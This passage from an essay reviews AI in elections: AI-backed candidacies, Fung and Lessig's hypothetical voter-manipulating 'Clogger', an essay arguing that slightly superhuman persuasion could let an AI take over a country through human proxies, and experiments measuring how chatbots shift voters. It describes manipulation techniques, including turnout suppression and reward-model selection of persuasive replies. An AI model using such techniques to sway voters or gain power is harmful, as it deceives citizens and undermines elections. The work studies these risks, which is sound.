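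*Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (McFarland, 2026) describes Miller's case. Miller said that people generally knew him as Victor and that nobody else in the race had that name. He argued that journalists had called him Victor Miller only because their style rules require a surname. He also complained that no other candidate had needed to confirm in writing that they were a person. His complaint made 11 claims, including that the state was violating his freedom of speech by forcing him to add his surname.

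Judge Alan B. Johnson denied Miller's request for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that would have protected his position during the case, on 29 May. He found that Miller was unlikely to succeed on the merits and had not suffered irreparable harm, the Wyoming Secretary of State's Office reported in *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026). Miller then amended his complaint, and the case was still pending in June, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026).

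Gray said in his statement on the ruling that a candidate "must be a human being, NOT an AI bot". Miller is human, and the dispute was over what the ballot should call him. The refusal of an emergency order did not settle whether a human candidate may promise to do whatever an AI decides. Miller's nephew Landon made the same promise when he ran for Cheyenne's city council in 2026. He registered under his full name, and he was on the city clerk's list of nine candidates for the ward, according to Y95 Country's *Cheyenne Man Blocked From Running as AI U.S. Senate Candidate*. Wyoming officials have therefore kept the AI's name off the ballot but have not prevented people from running on a promise to follow an AI's decisions.

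That arrangement depends on the human keeping his word and on whoever supplies the software. Wyoming Public Media reports that OpenAI shut VIC down in 2024 and that Miller has since worked on an AI of his own. If Miller had been elected mayor of Cheyenne, a company's decision could have left him without the adviser he had sworn to obey.

An AI bot called Gaitana was on the ballot, at least in name, in Colombia's congressional elections of 8 March 2026. Voters could choose "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence, in the contest for an Indigenous seat. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race* explains that Colombian law doesn't let non-humans register, so two people stood as the legal candidates. One was Carlos Redondo, an engineer from the Zenú people of the Caribbean coast who helped create the bot.

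Gaitana was to turn a 200-page bill into a few simple pictures and send them to the community. Members would answer yes or no, and the majority would decide the vote in parliament. Co-founder Natalia Aase told Acosta (*Gaitana IA*, 2026) that it was a "participatory AI" and nothing like ChatGPT, because it organised what users wrote and did not generate views of its own.

Gaitana won fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2% of those cast for the Indigenous seat. Acosta suggests that many people were sceptical of the digital approach. The result has very little to do with machine persuasion, though, because Gaitana's makers designed it to collect opinions, not change them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says Gaitana's platform drew on the views of more than 10,000 online users. That is over three times as many people as voted for it, but giving an opinion to a consultation tool is a much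 smaller commitment than voting for it.

Aase also argued that the system would resist manipulation because at least 100 people had to approve each decision, and nobody could manipulate that many people without knowing who they were. This is a reasonable defence against bribery or threats, but it would work less well if all 100 got their information from the same chatbot, because its operator could manipulate them without knowing their names.

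The closest thing to an AI running for office by itself is Claude2028, a mock US presidential campaign with no legal route to the presidency. The New World's *The AI candidate running for the White House* traces it to a joke by Jenny Nicholson, a former advertising creative, about a "Claude for President" sticker. Within an hour, her copy of Claude, Anthropic's AI, had drafted its principles and made a website. It then emailed journalists it had chosen itself, and about 40 people joined an online group to discuss the campaign.

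A human shaped even this platform. Nicholson's instructions to Claude2028 reflected her own broadly liberal values, and the same values appeared in its policies, so anyone who agreed with the AI was largely agreeing with her.

### An AI behind a human candidate

Voters who distrust machines in office don't have that reason to reject a human candidate whose campaign uses AI. In a 2023 essay, which Scientific American reprinted as *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig imagined a system called Clogger whose only aim is to maximise its client's chance of winning.

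It would use personal data to write a different message for each voter. It would improve by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and repeats those that earn a reward. It would also keep up a conversation with each voter for the whole campaign, using their earlier replies to plan its next message.

Because only votes count, the messages needn't be about politics. Clogger might send sports news to fans who lean towards the rival, to bury the rival's advertising, or make it seem that a voter's friends all support its client. It would choose its claims without regard to whether they were true. On the accounts in the last section that depend on why a persuader chose a message, such as Klenk's, this would be manipulation even when the messages were accurate.

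Fung and Lessig expect the other party to buy a similar machine, which they call Dogger. The candidate with the better machine would then win, and they conclude that in an important sense a machine would have won the election. The new president might follow the party's policies, even though these had little to do with why people voted as they did, or might keep taking Clogger's advice on how to get re-elected.

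One objection is that human consultants also try to win elections for whoever pays them, and we don't usually say that the consultant won. Clogger differs partly in degree. A consultant has to show the same few advertisements to millions of people, where journalists and rivals can see them, while Clogger would send countless private messages. Two machines of similar quality might also cancel out, so the essay's conclusion requires one to be clearly better, with an advantage larger than the margin of victory.

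The plan also has a practical difficulty, because reinforcement learning needs a reward and, with secret ballots, Clogger would never find out how any particular person had voted. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, estimates that $100 million would be enough to pay people to have 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI and report their opinions afterwards. But the essay notes that these reports come straight after the conversation, and that what people say they believe isn't always what they believe. A system trained this way would get very good at changing survey answers, but it might not get equally good at changing votes some weeks later. Follow-up surveys would narrow the gap, although they cost more and take longer.

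Fung and Lessig suggest stronger privacy laws, to deprive Clogger of data, and labels on AI messages. One of their sample labels gives Clogger's estimate that the message will raise the reader's chance of voting for Sam Jones by 0.0002%. If we read this invented figure as percentage points, sending one message to each of 100 million voters would gain Jones about 200 votes. Sending each voter a thousand messages would gain him 200,000, which could decide a close presidential election, if every message worked as well as the first.

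### How persuasive an AI would have to be

Fung and Lessig say that their scenario doesn't need superhuman AI. Others have debated whether an AI could be superhumanly persuasive, and what it could do if it were. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI only slightly more persuasive than the best humans could take over a country.

The essay's main evidence is historical. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte gained enormous power with human abilities, so an AI could pick human proxies and help them do the same. It could back many at once, drop those who made no progress and wait for a crisis, as Lenin did. The essay adds that some people already harm themselves under the influence of chatbots, which the press calls AI psychosis, but accepts that these people are probably more mentally ill than average.

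The essay offers these examples to answer the friend's argument that the market for power is mostly efficient, meaning that ambitious people have already tried the easy ways of getting power and others have learned to block them. A hacker can suddenly take control of a computer with a security flaw, whereas societies notice when something strange is happening and push back.

The historical examples are weaker evidence about elections than they look, because none of the three men won a majority in a free election. Lenin's party lost the Russian election of November 1917 and stayed in power by force, Bonaparte took over in a coup, and Hitler was appointed chancellor after his party had peaked at 37% in a free vote. They show what a persuasive leader can do with a determined minority and armed men. The examples also include only winners, and thousands of equally ambitious people must have failed.

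*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways for a stranger to change what people do in important matters. The essay notes that only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. Simon expects AI to have limited effects on elections, partly because people are generally sceptical of political messages.

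But the evolutionary argument applies to strangers and short conversations. Friends and partners probably influence people much more. Time has always limited that kind of influence, because a campaign can't assign a charming companion to every voter, but an AI company could. The essay describes a companion that half of its users would grow attached to within some months, and that would sway their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does. It puts the chance of building one at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods at 30%, and the chance for an AI that could win people's trust in conversation, even after they had been warned it might lie, at 15%. The essay calls these numbers "very made-up".

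The persuasive edge a candidate needs depends largely on how close the race is. A candidate behind by 49.8% to 50.2% needs to convert just over one voter in 500, so a slight edge would be enough. One behind by 45% to 55% needs to convert 25 times as many.

The view that people adapt seems right over several elections, but they may adapt too late to affect any single one. If a new technique works for six weeks before everyone learns to recognise it, a campaign that uses it in the last six weeks before the vote will already have won. Voters and the other party would be better prepared for the next election.

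### Assigning the AI to a side at random

An AI's candidacy is a poor test of whether AI can persuade voters, because the result also depends on the human who runs on its behalf, its platform and its rivals. Researchers can separate the AI's effect from these other factors by having the same AI argue for rival candidates. They randomly assign each voter to talk with a version that argues for candidate A or one that argues for candidate B, while a control group talks about something else.

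Suppose an AI moves voters *a* points towards A when it argues for A, and *b* points towards B when it argues for B. If both numbers are 4, the AI helps whichever side it is given, so its success depends more on the persuader than on the case. If *a* is 7 and *b* is 1, most of its success with A came from having A's case to argue. The smaller number is more worrying, because it measures how far the AI can move voters towards the side with the weaker case. An AI with two large and equal numbers would be a symmetric weapon, in the terms of Scott Alexander's essay.

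A gap between *a* and *b* can have causes other than the quality of the arguments. Voters may know less about one candidate, which leaves more room to persuade them. The AI's training may have made it argue more readily for one party than for the other. And if most participants already support A, few are left for the AI to win over.

During the 2024 presidential race, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot whose task was to increase support for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, 404 Media reports. Waldron (2026) says in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that in this and related experiments across four countries, chatbots could move voters in either direction, often by ten points or more among people who had opposed the chatbot's side.

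In principle, researchers could also assign the AI to campaigns in real elections. They would find local races between two evenly matched candidates, give the AI to one of them at random, and count how often that candidate won. If the AI raised the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, they would need about 200 races for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. They could use fewer races if they compared vote shares, which carry more information than wins. Either way, a handful of AI candidates is far too few. Many people would also object to an experiment that might change who governs them, which is a good reason to randomise individual voters instead, in numbers too small to affect the result.

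Even a perfectly symmetrical result wouldn't prove manipulation, because both sides may have good arguments. A voter who hears only the case for lower taxes may reasonably move one way, and a voter who hears only the case for better schools may reasonably move the other, even if neither is told anything false. To test for manipulation, the researchers could add a second stage in which each participant hears the other side's best reply and has time to check the claims. Some of the effect should survive if the first conversation gave people good reasons, but most of it should disappear if it depended on false claims or on leaving out the other side.

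## Experiments on voters' choice of candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) gives the full results of the American experiment in which David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned an AI to argue for Harris or Trump. The same team ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' elections in 2025, and a smaller one on a ballot measure in Massachusetts.

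Before 2025, researchers mostly tested single AI-written messages that people read. Some of these studies asked only what readers thought of the messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people can think well of a message without changing their minds, so it tested whether the messages changed readers' views on policies, and found that they could. In a conversation, an AI can respond to what a person thinks, which *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that older kinds of targeted advertising could not do. Conversations with an AI had weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, which many researchers had thought argument could not change. Lin and colleagues wanted to know whether such conversations could also change opinions of presidential candidates.

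It is less clear that a conversation persuades people more than a single written message does. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised messages nor interactive exchanges were clearly more persuasive than a generic AI-written message. Lin and colleagues had no group that read a single message, so their experiments can show that a conversation changes minds but not that it works better than a written message.

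### How the American experiment worked

Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 people between 22 August and 5 September 2024 through Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, two websites where people take part in studies for pay. The sample had 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. Participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump) and rated their chance of voting from 0 to 100. They also said what they would do if the election were held that day, with options that included voting for a third party and not voting.

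About half the participants, picked at random, then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19. The others chose a personal quality, such as integrity, from another list of 19. Everyone wrote a few lines about why their choice mattered and how the candidates differed on it. The AI received these answers and the person's scores, then argued for the candidate the researchers had randomly assigned to it. It could search the internet before replying. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

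The AI had instructions to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based" and to pursue two goals. The first was to raise support for its candidate. The second was to encourage that candidate's supporters to vote and to talk the rival's supporters out of voting, for example by arguing that a single vote wouldn't change the result.

Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But in the American experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and explained its real instructions only in a debriefing. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, the conversations in that experiment would count as manipulation even if everything the AI wrote was true.

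This experiment randomly assigned everyone to talk with an AI arguing for Harris or one arguing for Trump, so it compared those two groups with each other and had no control group. If both AIs were equally effective, each would account for half of the gap between the groups. This matters when comparing the result with those of advertising experiments, which usually test one message against no message.

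### Changes in preference and stated vote

The Canadian and Polish experiments followed the same basic plan, but every participant discussed a policy issue, and the AI no longer tried to discourage the rival's supporters from voting. Canadians elect local members of parliament, so the researchers asked them whether they would vote for Mark Carney's Liberals, Pierre Poilievre's Conservatives or another party. In Poland, the two main candidates for president were Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki.

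Many Canadians and Poles talked with versions of the AI that had to avoid certain techniques, such as using facts. The table covers only the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles who talked with the standard version. It shows the gap between the two randomly assigned groups, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Election | Preference (0–100 scale) | Stated vote for the first candidate (percentage points) | Stated vote for the second candidate (percentage points) |
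|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Harris, Trump | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4) | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada: Carney, Poilievre | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, first round: Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

All nine intervals exclude zero. In the American sample, after adjusting for how people had planned to vote at the start, Harris led Trump by about 13 percentage points among those who had talked with the pro-Harris AI and by about 7.5 among those who had talked with the pro-Trump AI.

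Lin and colleagues also compared people's answers before and after the conversation, which gives a figure for each side:

- In the United States, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on the preference scale. The pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump.
- In Canada, participants moved on average 4.6 points towards Carney or 5.2 towards Poilievre, depending on which AI they met.
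- In Poland, they moved 5.2 points in either direction.

Voters who did not support the AI's candidate at the start shifted the most. In Canada and Poland, the share of them who said they would vote for that candidate rose by about ten percentage points. The AI helped whichever side it argued for, and in those two countries it helped each side by nearly the same amount, which suggests that its success there depended more on its ability to persuade than on the strength of the case for either candidate.

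The before-and-after figures are less reliable than the random comparison, because people don't answer the same question identically twice. Most Trump supporters start near the top of the scale, so any carelessness in their second answer will usually bring them closer to Harris, whichever AI they talked with. The random comparison avoids this problem. In Lin and colleagues' statistical model, the gap between the two AIs' effects was about 3.7 points for people who started some 40 points to the Trump side of the average, and about 2.1 for people equally far to the Harris side. Trump supporters still seem to have been easier to move, but the difference is smaller than in the before-and-after figures (3.9 and 1.51).

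### Whether people intended to vote

In the United States, supporters of each candidate rated their chance of voting higher after talking with the AI that backed their candidate than after talking with the one that backed the opponent. The difference was 2.2 points for Trump supporters and 2.1 for Harris supporters. At least half of each group had already given the maximum rating of 100 before the conversation. Among the rest, the difference was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters.

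The attempts to discourage the rival candidate's supporters from voting failed. After an AI gave them reasons not to vote, they rated their chance of voting 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than before, which is indistinguishable from no change.

In the American results, the AI changed preferences mainly among people who opposed its candidate, yet the share who said they would vote for that candidate rose by similar amounts among opponents and supporters. Lin and colleagues suggest this was because the AI won over some opponents and persuaded some half-hearted supporters to vote.

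The effects on turnout were inconsistent elsewhere. Trzaskowski's supporters rated their chance of voting 4.4 points higher after talking with an AI that argued for him, but Nawrocki's supporters showed no clear change, and neither did Carney's or Poilievre's. Canadians who had not initially given the highest rating rated their chance more than five points higher after talking with an AI that argued for their candidate. But people who start below the maximum often give a higher rating when asked again, and the randomized comparison found no clear effect.

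Ordinary campaigns, by contrast, find it easier to get supporters to the polls than to change minds. The experiments don't contradict this, because half the participants already put their chance of voting at 100, which left little room to measure an increase.

### A ballot measure on psychedelic drugs

In the week before the 2024 election, the team ran an experiment with 501 people on Question 4, a proposal to license and legalise psychedelic substances in Massachusetts. This one had a real control group, who talked with an AI that argued that cats are better than dogs. Participants rated their support for the measure from 0 to 100, and their starting answer decided which AIs they could meet:

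- Strong opponents (below 20) talked with an AI arguing for a yes vote or with the control AI. The yes AI raised their support by 14.8 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 23.7.
- Strong supporters (above 80) talked with an AI arguing for a no vote or with the control AI. The no AI lowered their support by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9).
- Everyone in between talked with either the yes AI or the no AI. The two groups ended up 22.7 points apart (17.0 to 28.5).

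If the two AIs were equally effective on people in the middle, each moved them by about 11 points, several times the effect in the presidential race. Ordinary campaigns also have more success with ballot measures, and few voters would have had a settled view on licensing psychedelics.

The conversations also changed some related opinions. Strong opponents became 17 points more favourable to legalising psychedelics in general and nearly eight points more favourable to legalising drugs. Their views on cannabis did not change detectably. People may have known more about cannabis, or the arguments about psychedelics may not have seemed relevant to it.

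The AI arguing for a yes vote appears to have been much more effective than the AI arguing for a no vote among people who started out firmly against the measure. But the groups were small, with only 99 strong opponents, so the intervals are wide. The difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and Lin and colleagues removed a sentence about what it might mean.

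### Why Canadians and Poles moved further

The gap in preference was more than three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States. Lin and colleagues suggest three possible reasons but tested none of them.

The first explanation is that Americans already knew a great deal about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, so the AI had less to tell them. This explanation has the best outside support, because Broockman and Kalla found the same pattern in the 2020 race, and the Massachusetts result fits it too. Americans' views were also more fixed. The statistical model, which relies mainly on people's starting answers, accounts for 94% of the variation in Americans' final answers, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland.

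Another suggestion is that voters are easier to move when there are more than two serious parties. After the conversations, nearly half of the Polish sample still named neither main candidate for the first round or did not intend to vote, compared with about a fifth of Canadians and a tenth of Americans. Many of those Poles may have had little loyalty to either main candidate. But the number of candidates can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps grew to 11.4 points for Trzaskowski's vote and 13.3 for Nawrocki's when the researchers asked Poles about a run-off between those two alone. If this suggestion is right, the effect probably depends on how many voters are not firmly committed to a candidate.

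The third possibility is that the American AI undermined its own case by trying to persuade a Trump supporter, in the same conversation, that Harris was the better candidate and that voting was pointless. Lin and colleagues had expected this combination to maximize the AI's effect, but later thought it might have confused the message.

The experiments also differed in topic. About half of the Americans discussed a candidate's personal qualities, while the Canadians and Poles all discussed policy. Among the Americans, the gap in preference was about 3.8 points in policy conversations and about 2.0 in conversations about personal qualities. If all the Americans had discussed policy, their overall gap would probably have been about one point larger, which leaves about six points of the seven-point difference between the countries unexplained.

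The choice of AI model probably doesn't explain the rest. The Canadians talked with one of three models and the Poles with one of two, and Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in how persuasive the models were.

### Six weeks later

The researchers contacted the American participants again between 4 October and 2 November, an average of 41 days after the conversation, and 84% took part. Lin and colleagues report that slightly more than a third of the original effect remained. If everyone who didn't return had gone back to their earlier views, about a quarter of the effect would have remained.

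The team calculated these figures using a method they had registered in advance. They measured how well each person's change straight after the conversation predicted their change six weeks later, rather than comparing the two groups. If a ten-point shift on the day typically goes with a 3.4-point shift at the follow-up, they count 34% of the effect as having lasted.

This method can make an error in the first answer look like a lasting effect. Suppose a voter whose real position is 70 carelessly answers 60 before the conversation, then answers 70 straight after it and 70 again six weeks later. The AI has changed nothing, but the voter is recorded as shifting ten points and keeping the whole shift. Lin and colleagues allow for people's starting answers, which reduces the problem but can't remove it, because the error is in those answers. They tested the method on simulated data and it worked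 well, but their simulated voters made no errors of this kind.

A direct comparison of the two groups doesn't have this problem. At the follow-up, the gap in preference was about 26% of its original size, or three-quarters of a point on the scale, and could easily have been due to chance. The gap in Harris's stated vote was 3.0 percentage points, almost as large as on the day of the conversations, while the gap in Trump's was 0.04 points. A lasting effect on one candidate's vote and none on the other's would be strange, so the follow-up was probably too small to measure either of them well. Some of the effect may have lasted until the eve of the election, but the estimate of a third is much less certain than the immediate results.

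Lin and colleagues report no follow-up for Canada or Poland, where the effects were largest.

### What the referees objected to

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the replies to them as a *Peer Review File*. The first version of the paper had only the two American experiments. The team added experiments in Canada and Poland partly because a referee wanted evidence from other AI models and a proper test of why the AI was persuasive. The new experiments also repeated the main result in both countries.

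The participants were paid volunteers, which is the most important objection to applying the results to real elections. One referee noted that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than other voters, who would also be busy or suspicious. Lin and colleagues agreed, and added that it would be a major challenge for a campaign to get people to talk with its chatbot, especially the rival's supporters, who had responded most. Their data support this concern, since people who trusted AI more tended to move further and people who were more involved in politics moved less. Dropouts seem to have mattered less. About 6% of Americans and 10% or 11% of Canadians and Poles left before the end, with no sign that one side's AI drove more of them away.

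Several referees questioned whether a shift of two or three points on a 100-point scale would change many votes. The researchers replied with figures showing that stated votes had changed too, which is a good answer. They also conceded that the effects were not much larger than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the American presidential race. When the paper came out, Rand told Scientific American that the findings count against the idea that people's minds about politics are extremely hard to change. The Canadian and Polish results support his claim better than the American ones.

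Another complaint was that the team had tested dozens of outcomes and subgroups, some of which would look significant by chance. The researchers first answered that they had registered their main predictions in advance. They later added a statistical correction for the number of tests, and the main results remained significant.

None of the referees asked whether participants were saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The researchers had described the AI as neutral, which makes this less likely, but anyone who had just spent eight minutes reading praise of Harris could probably guess the study's purpose. The AI openly gave the rival's supporters reasons not to vote. If they had simply been going along with it, they should have said they were less likely to vote, but they didn't. This isn't conclusive evidence against the concern, because people may be more reluctant to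 say that they won't vote than to give a candidate a slightly better score.

Finally, the experiments measured what people said they would do, and nobody knows how they voted. Lin and colleagues deliberately did not measure actual votes, and they debriefed participants before the election so that the study would not affect the result. Official records could later have shown which of the American participants voted, though not whom they chose, but the debriefing might already have undone any effect the AI had.

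## Experiments on facts, emotion and personal targeting

The Canadian and Polish experiments also tested why the AI was persuasive. Some participants talked with a version that had to keep its case general and avoid facts and evidence, and this version shifted their preferences much less. The table shows the gap in preference, on the scale from 0 to 100, between the groups that talked with the rival AIs.

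| Election | Standard version | Version without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland | 9.9 | 2.2 |

Stated votes for Poilievre followed the same pattern. The gap was 9.8 percentage points with the standard version and 2.9 without facts.

But besides facts, Lin and colleagues' instructions banned counterevidence, critical thinking and any strategy based on reason, and the restricted AI spent less time answering likely objections. So the experiment shows that an AI is less persuasive when it loses both facts and arguments, but not how much each contributes. Under the ban, Canadians still moved 2.0 points towards Carney or 2.5 towards Poilievre, so general praise and metaphors must have had some effect.

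The team also had two AI models score how much the persuading AI used each of 27 techniques, from storytelling to stirring up anger. According to the summary in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), giving factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. This is weaker evidence than the ban, because the AI chose its techniques partly in response to the voter. A technique can look effective because the AI used it on people who were already moving towards its view.

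### Model size, training and instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, avoided this problem by assigning the techniques at random. Their three survey experiments collected about 77,000 responses from British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about one of 707 political issues, discussed the issue with one of 19 AI models, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns, which took about nine minutes.

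The average conversation moved opinion by about nine points. The table shows how much various changes added to the effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second AI choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 |
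| A second AI choosing the replies of companies' own models | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| An instruction to give information | 2.3 |
| Data about the participant | 0.4 |

The first row shows that an AI persuades people more in conversation than with a single message. This largely answers a question that Argyle and colleagues had left open, at least for immediate effects. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

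Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same conversational training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. The newer of the two GPT-4o versions moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (about 9), both of which are probably much larger. The two GPT-4o versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them must come from OpenAI's later training. OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell what made the newer version more persuasive.

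The "second AI" in the table is a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this filter, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from about six points to nine, matching the older GPT-4o. Companies' own models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

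Fung and Lessig's imaginary Clogger would improve in much the same way. The experiments show that a campaign could do this with survey answers and a small free model, although the gains might not change how people vote.

### Eight ways to argue

Each AI received one of eight instructions. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to give facts and evidence, tell stories, show that similar people agreed, appeal to the person's own moral values, or argue like a British member of parliament. Another told it to draw out the person's views before arguing, a method known as deep canvassing. The last described all these methods and let the AI choose.

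Telling the AI to give information worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. The deep canvassing result is surprising, because Broockman and Kalla found in 2016 that human canvassers could use it to lastingly reduce prejudice. In a seven-turn conversation, an AI that listens first may have too little time left to argue.

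The team then counted fact-checkable claims, meaning statements specific enough to check, whether or not they are true. Instructions that led the AI to make more claims also made it more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to give information and fewer than ten otherwise. Across all the versions of the AI the team tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

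This is good evidence that information matters, but it doesn't prove that each claim adds persuasion, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. An AI that presents many facts may also write longer or more confident messages.

The methods worked better together. The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These contained 22 claims on average and had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

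### A different result with newer models

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summed up these findings by saying that the most persuasive bots give out the most information. That may not be true of later models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction to use information in two experiments with 19,145 Americans and found no overall increase in persuasion.

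The second experiment, in November 2025, compared four leading models. Each tried to change people's minds about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or offering undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition. The table shows by how many percentage points each model changed the share of people who agreed with its side.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Both combined |
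|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok (16.7 points to 10.7) is too large to be chance, but its lead over GPT-5 (14.5) could be. The ranking also depends on the instructions, since GPT-5 with the plain instruction matched Claude's best result.

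The information instruction nearly halved GPT-5's effect. In the first experiment, it had also reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. The other three models in that experiment gained less than two points from it, which could easily be chance.

All four newer models moved people further towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one. Each AI argued against whatever the participant already believed, so different people heard the liberal and conservative arguments. The result therefore doesn't show that the models argue better for liberal policies.

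The researchers had an AI score 4,790 conversations for the models' use of ten strategies. Opinions moved most in conversations where the model suggested an action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when given the plain instruction. Citing sources and numbers made no measurable difference. Opinions moved less in conversations where the model rebutted the person.

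Chen and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. The cause could run the other way, because an AI is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has begun to agree and to rebut someone who keeps objecting. The randomised comparison of instructions is stronger evidence. It covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the British experiments, but it shows that telling an AI to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive.

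### Emotional appeals

Voting requires action as well as an opinion, and facts may be less useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as farm animals and child poverty. One of their eight instructions to the AI was to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images, and another was to give facts about the issue.

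The instruction to use facts was among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, while the other instructions, including the emotional one, raised it by up to 23.7. Ranking instructions by their effect on opinions can therefore give the wrong order for their effect on behaviour. Most of the instructions had similar effects on signing, so this doesn't show that emotion is especially powerful.

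Emotional language looks less effective in experiments on charitable giving. According to Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, it changed people's trust and empathy in conversations with an AI, but did not consistently change how much they donated. A campaign that judged its chatbot by how warmly voters felt about it might therefore not choose the version that wins the most votes.

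Researchers have mostly tested emotional appeals in text, in short conversations, and on subjects the researchers chose. A model that argues drily by habit may also be a poor test of how well a frightening story persuades, especially one about the voter's own street. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues describe in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the AI relied heavily on logic and factual knowledge, while human debaters told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponents.

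### Personal targeting

Salvi and colleagues also produced the best-known evidence that personal data makes an AI more persuasive. They arranged ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and randomly assigned each participant a side. GPT-4 argued the other side in some debates. In half of these, it received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, with instructions to use them.

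When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with its side were about 50% higher than when it didn't. If the information made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about one time in 25. There were only 150 debates of each kind, and in a sample that small, a modest benefit would be detected only if it happened to look large. GPT-4's writing was very similar with and without the information on the features the researchers measured, such as tone and use of pronouns, which makes it harder to say what the information changed.

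Larger experiments have found much smaller effects from personal targeting. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: putting the participant's opinion and reasons in the AI's instructions, training models on conversations that included personal details, and giving those details to the reward model. Together these methods added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method added more than one point. So targeting works in these conditions, but it contributes only about a twentieth of the average effect.

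The Polish election experiment is less informative. Without personalisation, the gap in preference fell from 9.9 points to 8.4. This drop could be due to chance, but the interval also includes a loss of up to six points. Personalisation seemed to make Trzaskowski's supporters more likely to say they would vote and Nawrocki's supporters less likely, so neither result is very reliable.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, cite another positive result, in which ChatGPT wrote messages to suit people's psychological profiles. Readers found these messages more persuasive than generic ones and were willing to pay or donate more after reading them. The difference from the British results may partly reflect what else the AI could learn about the person. Unlike the writer of a one-off message, a chatbot can read someone's objections and answer them. Salvi's debates fall somewhere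 between one-off messages and such conversations, because participants argued an assigned side and so revealed little about their own views.

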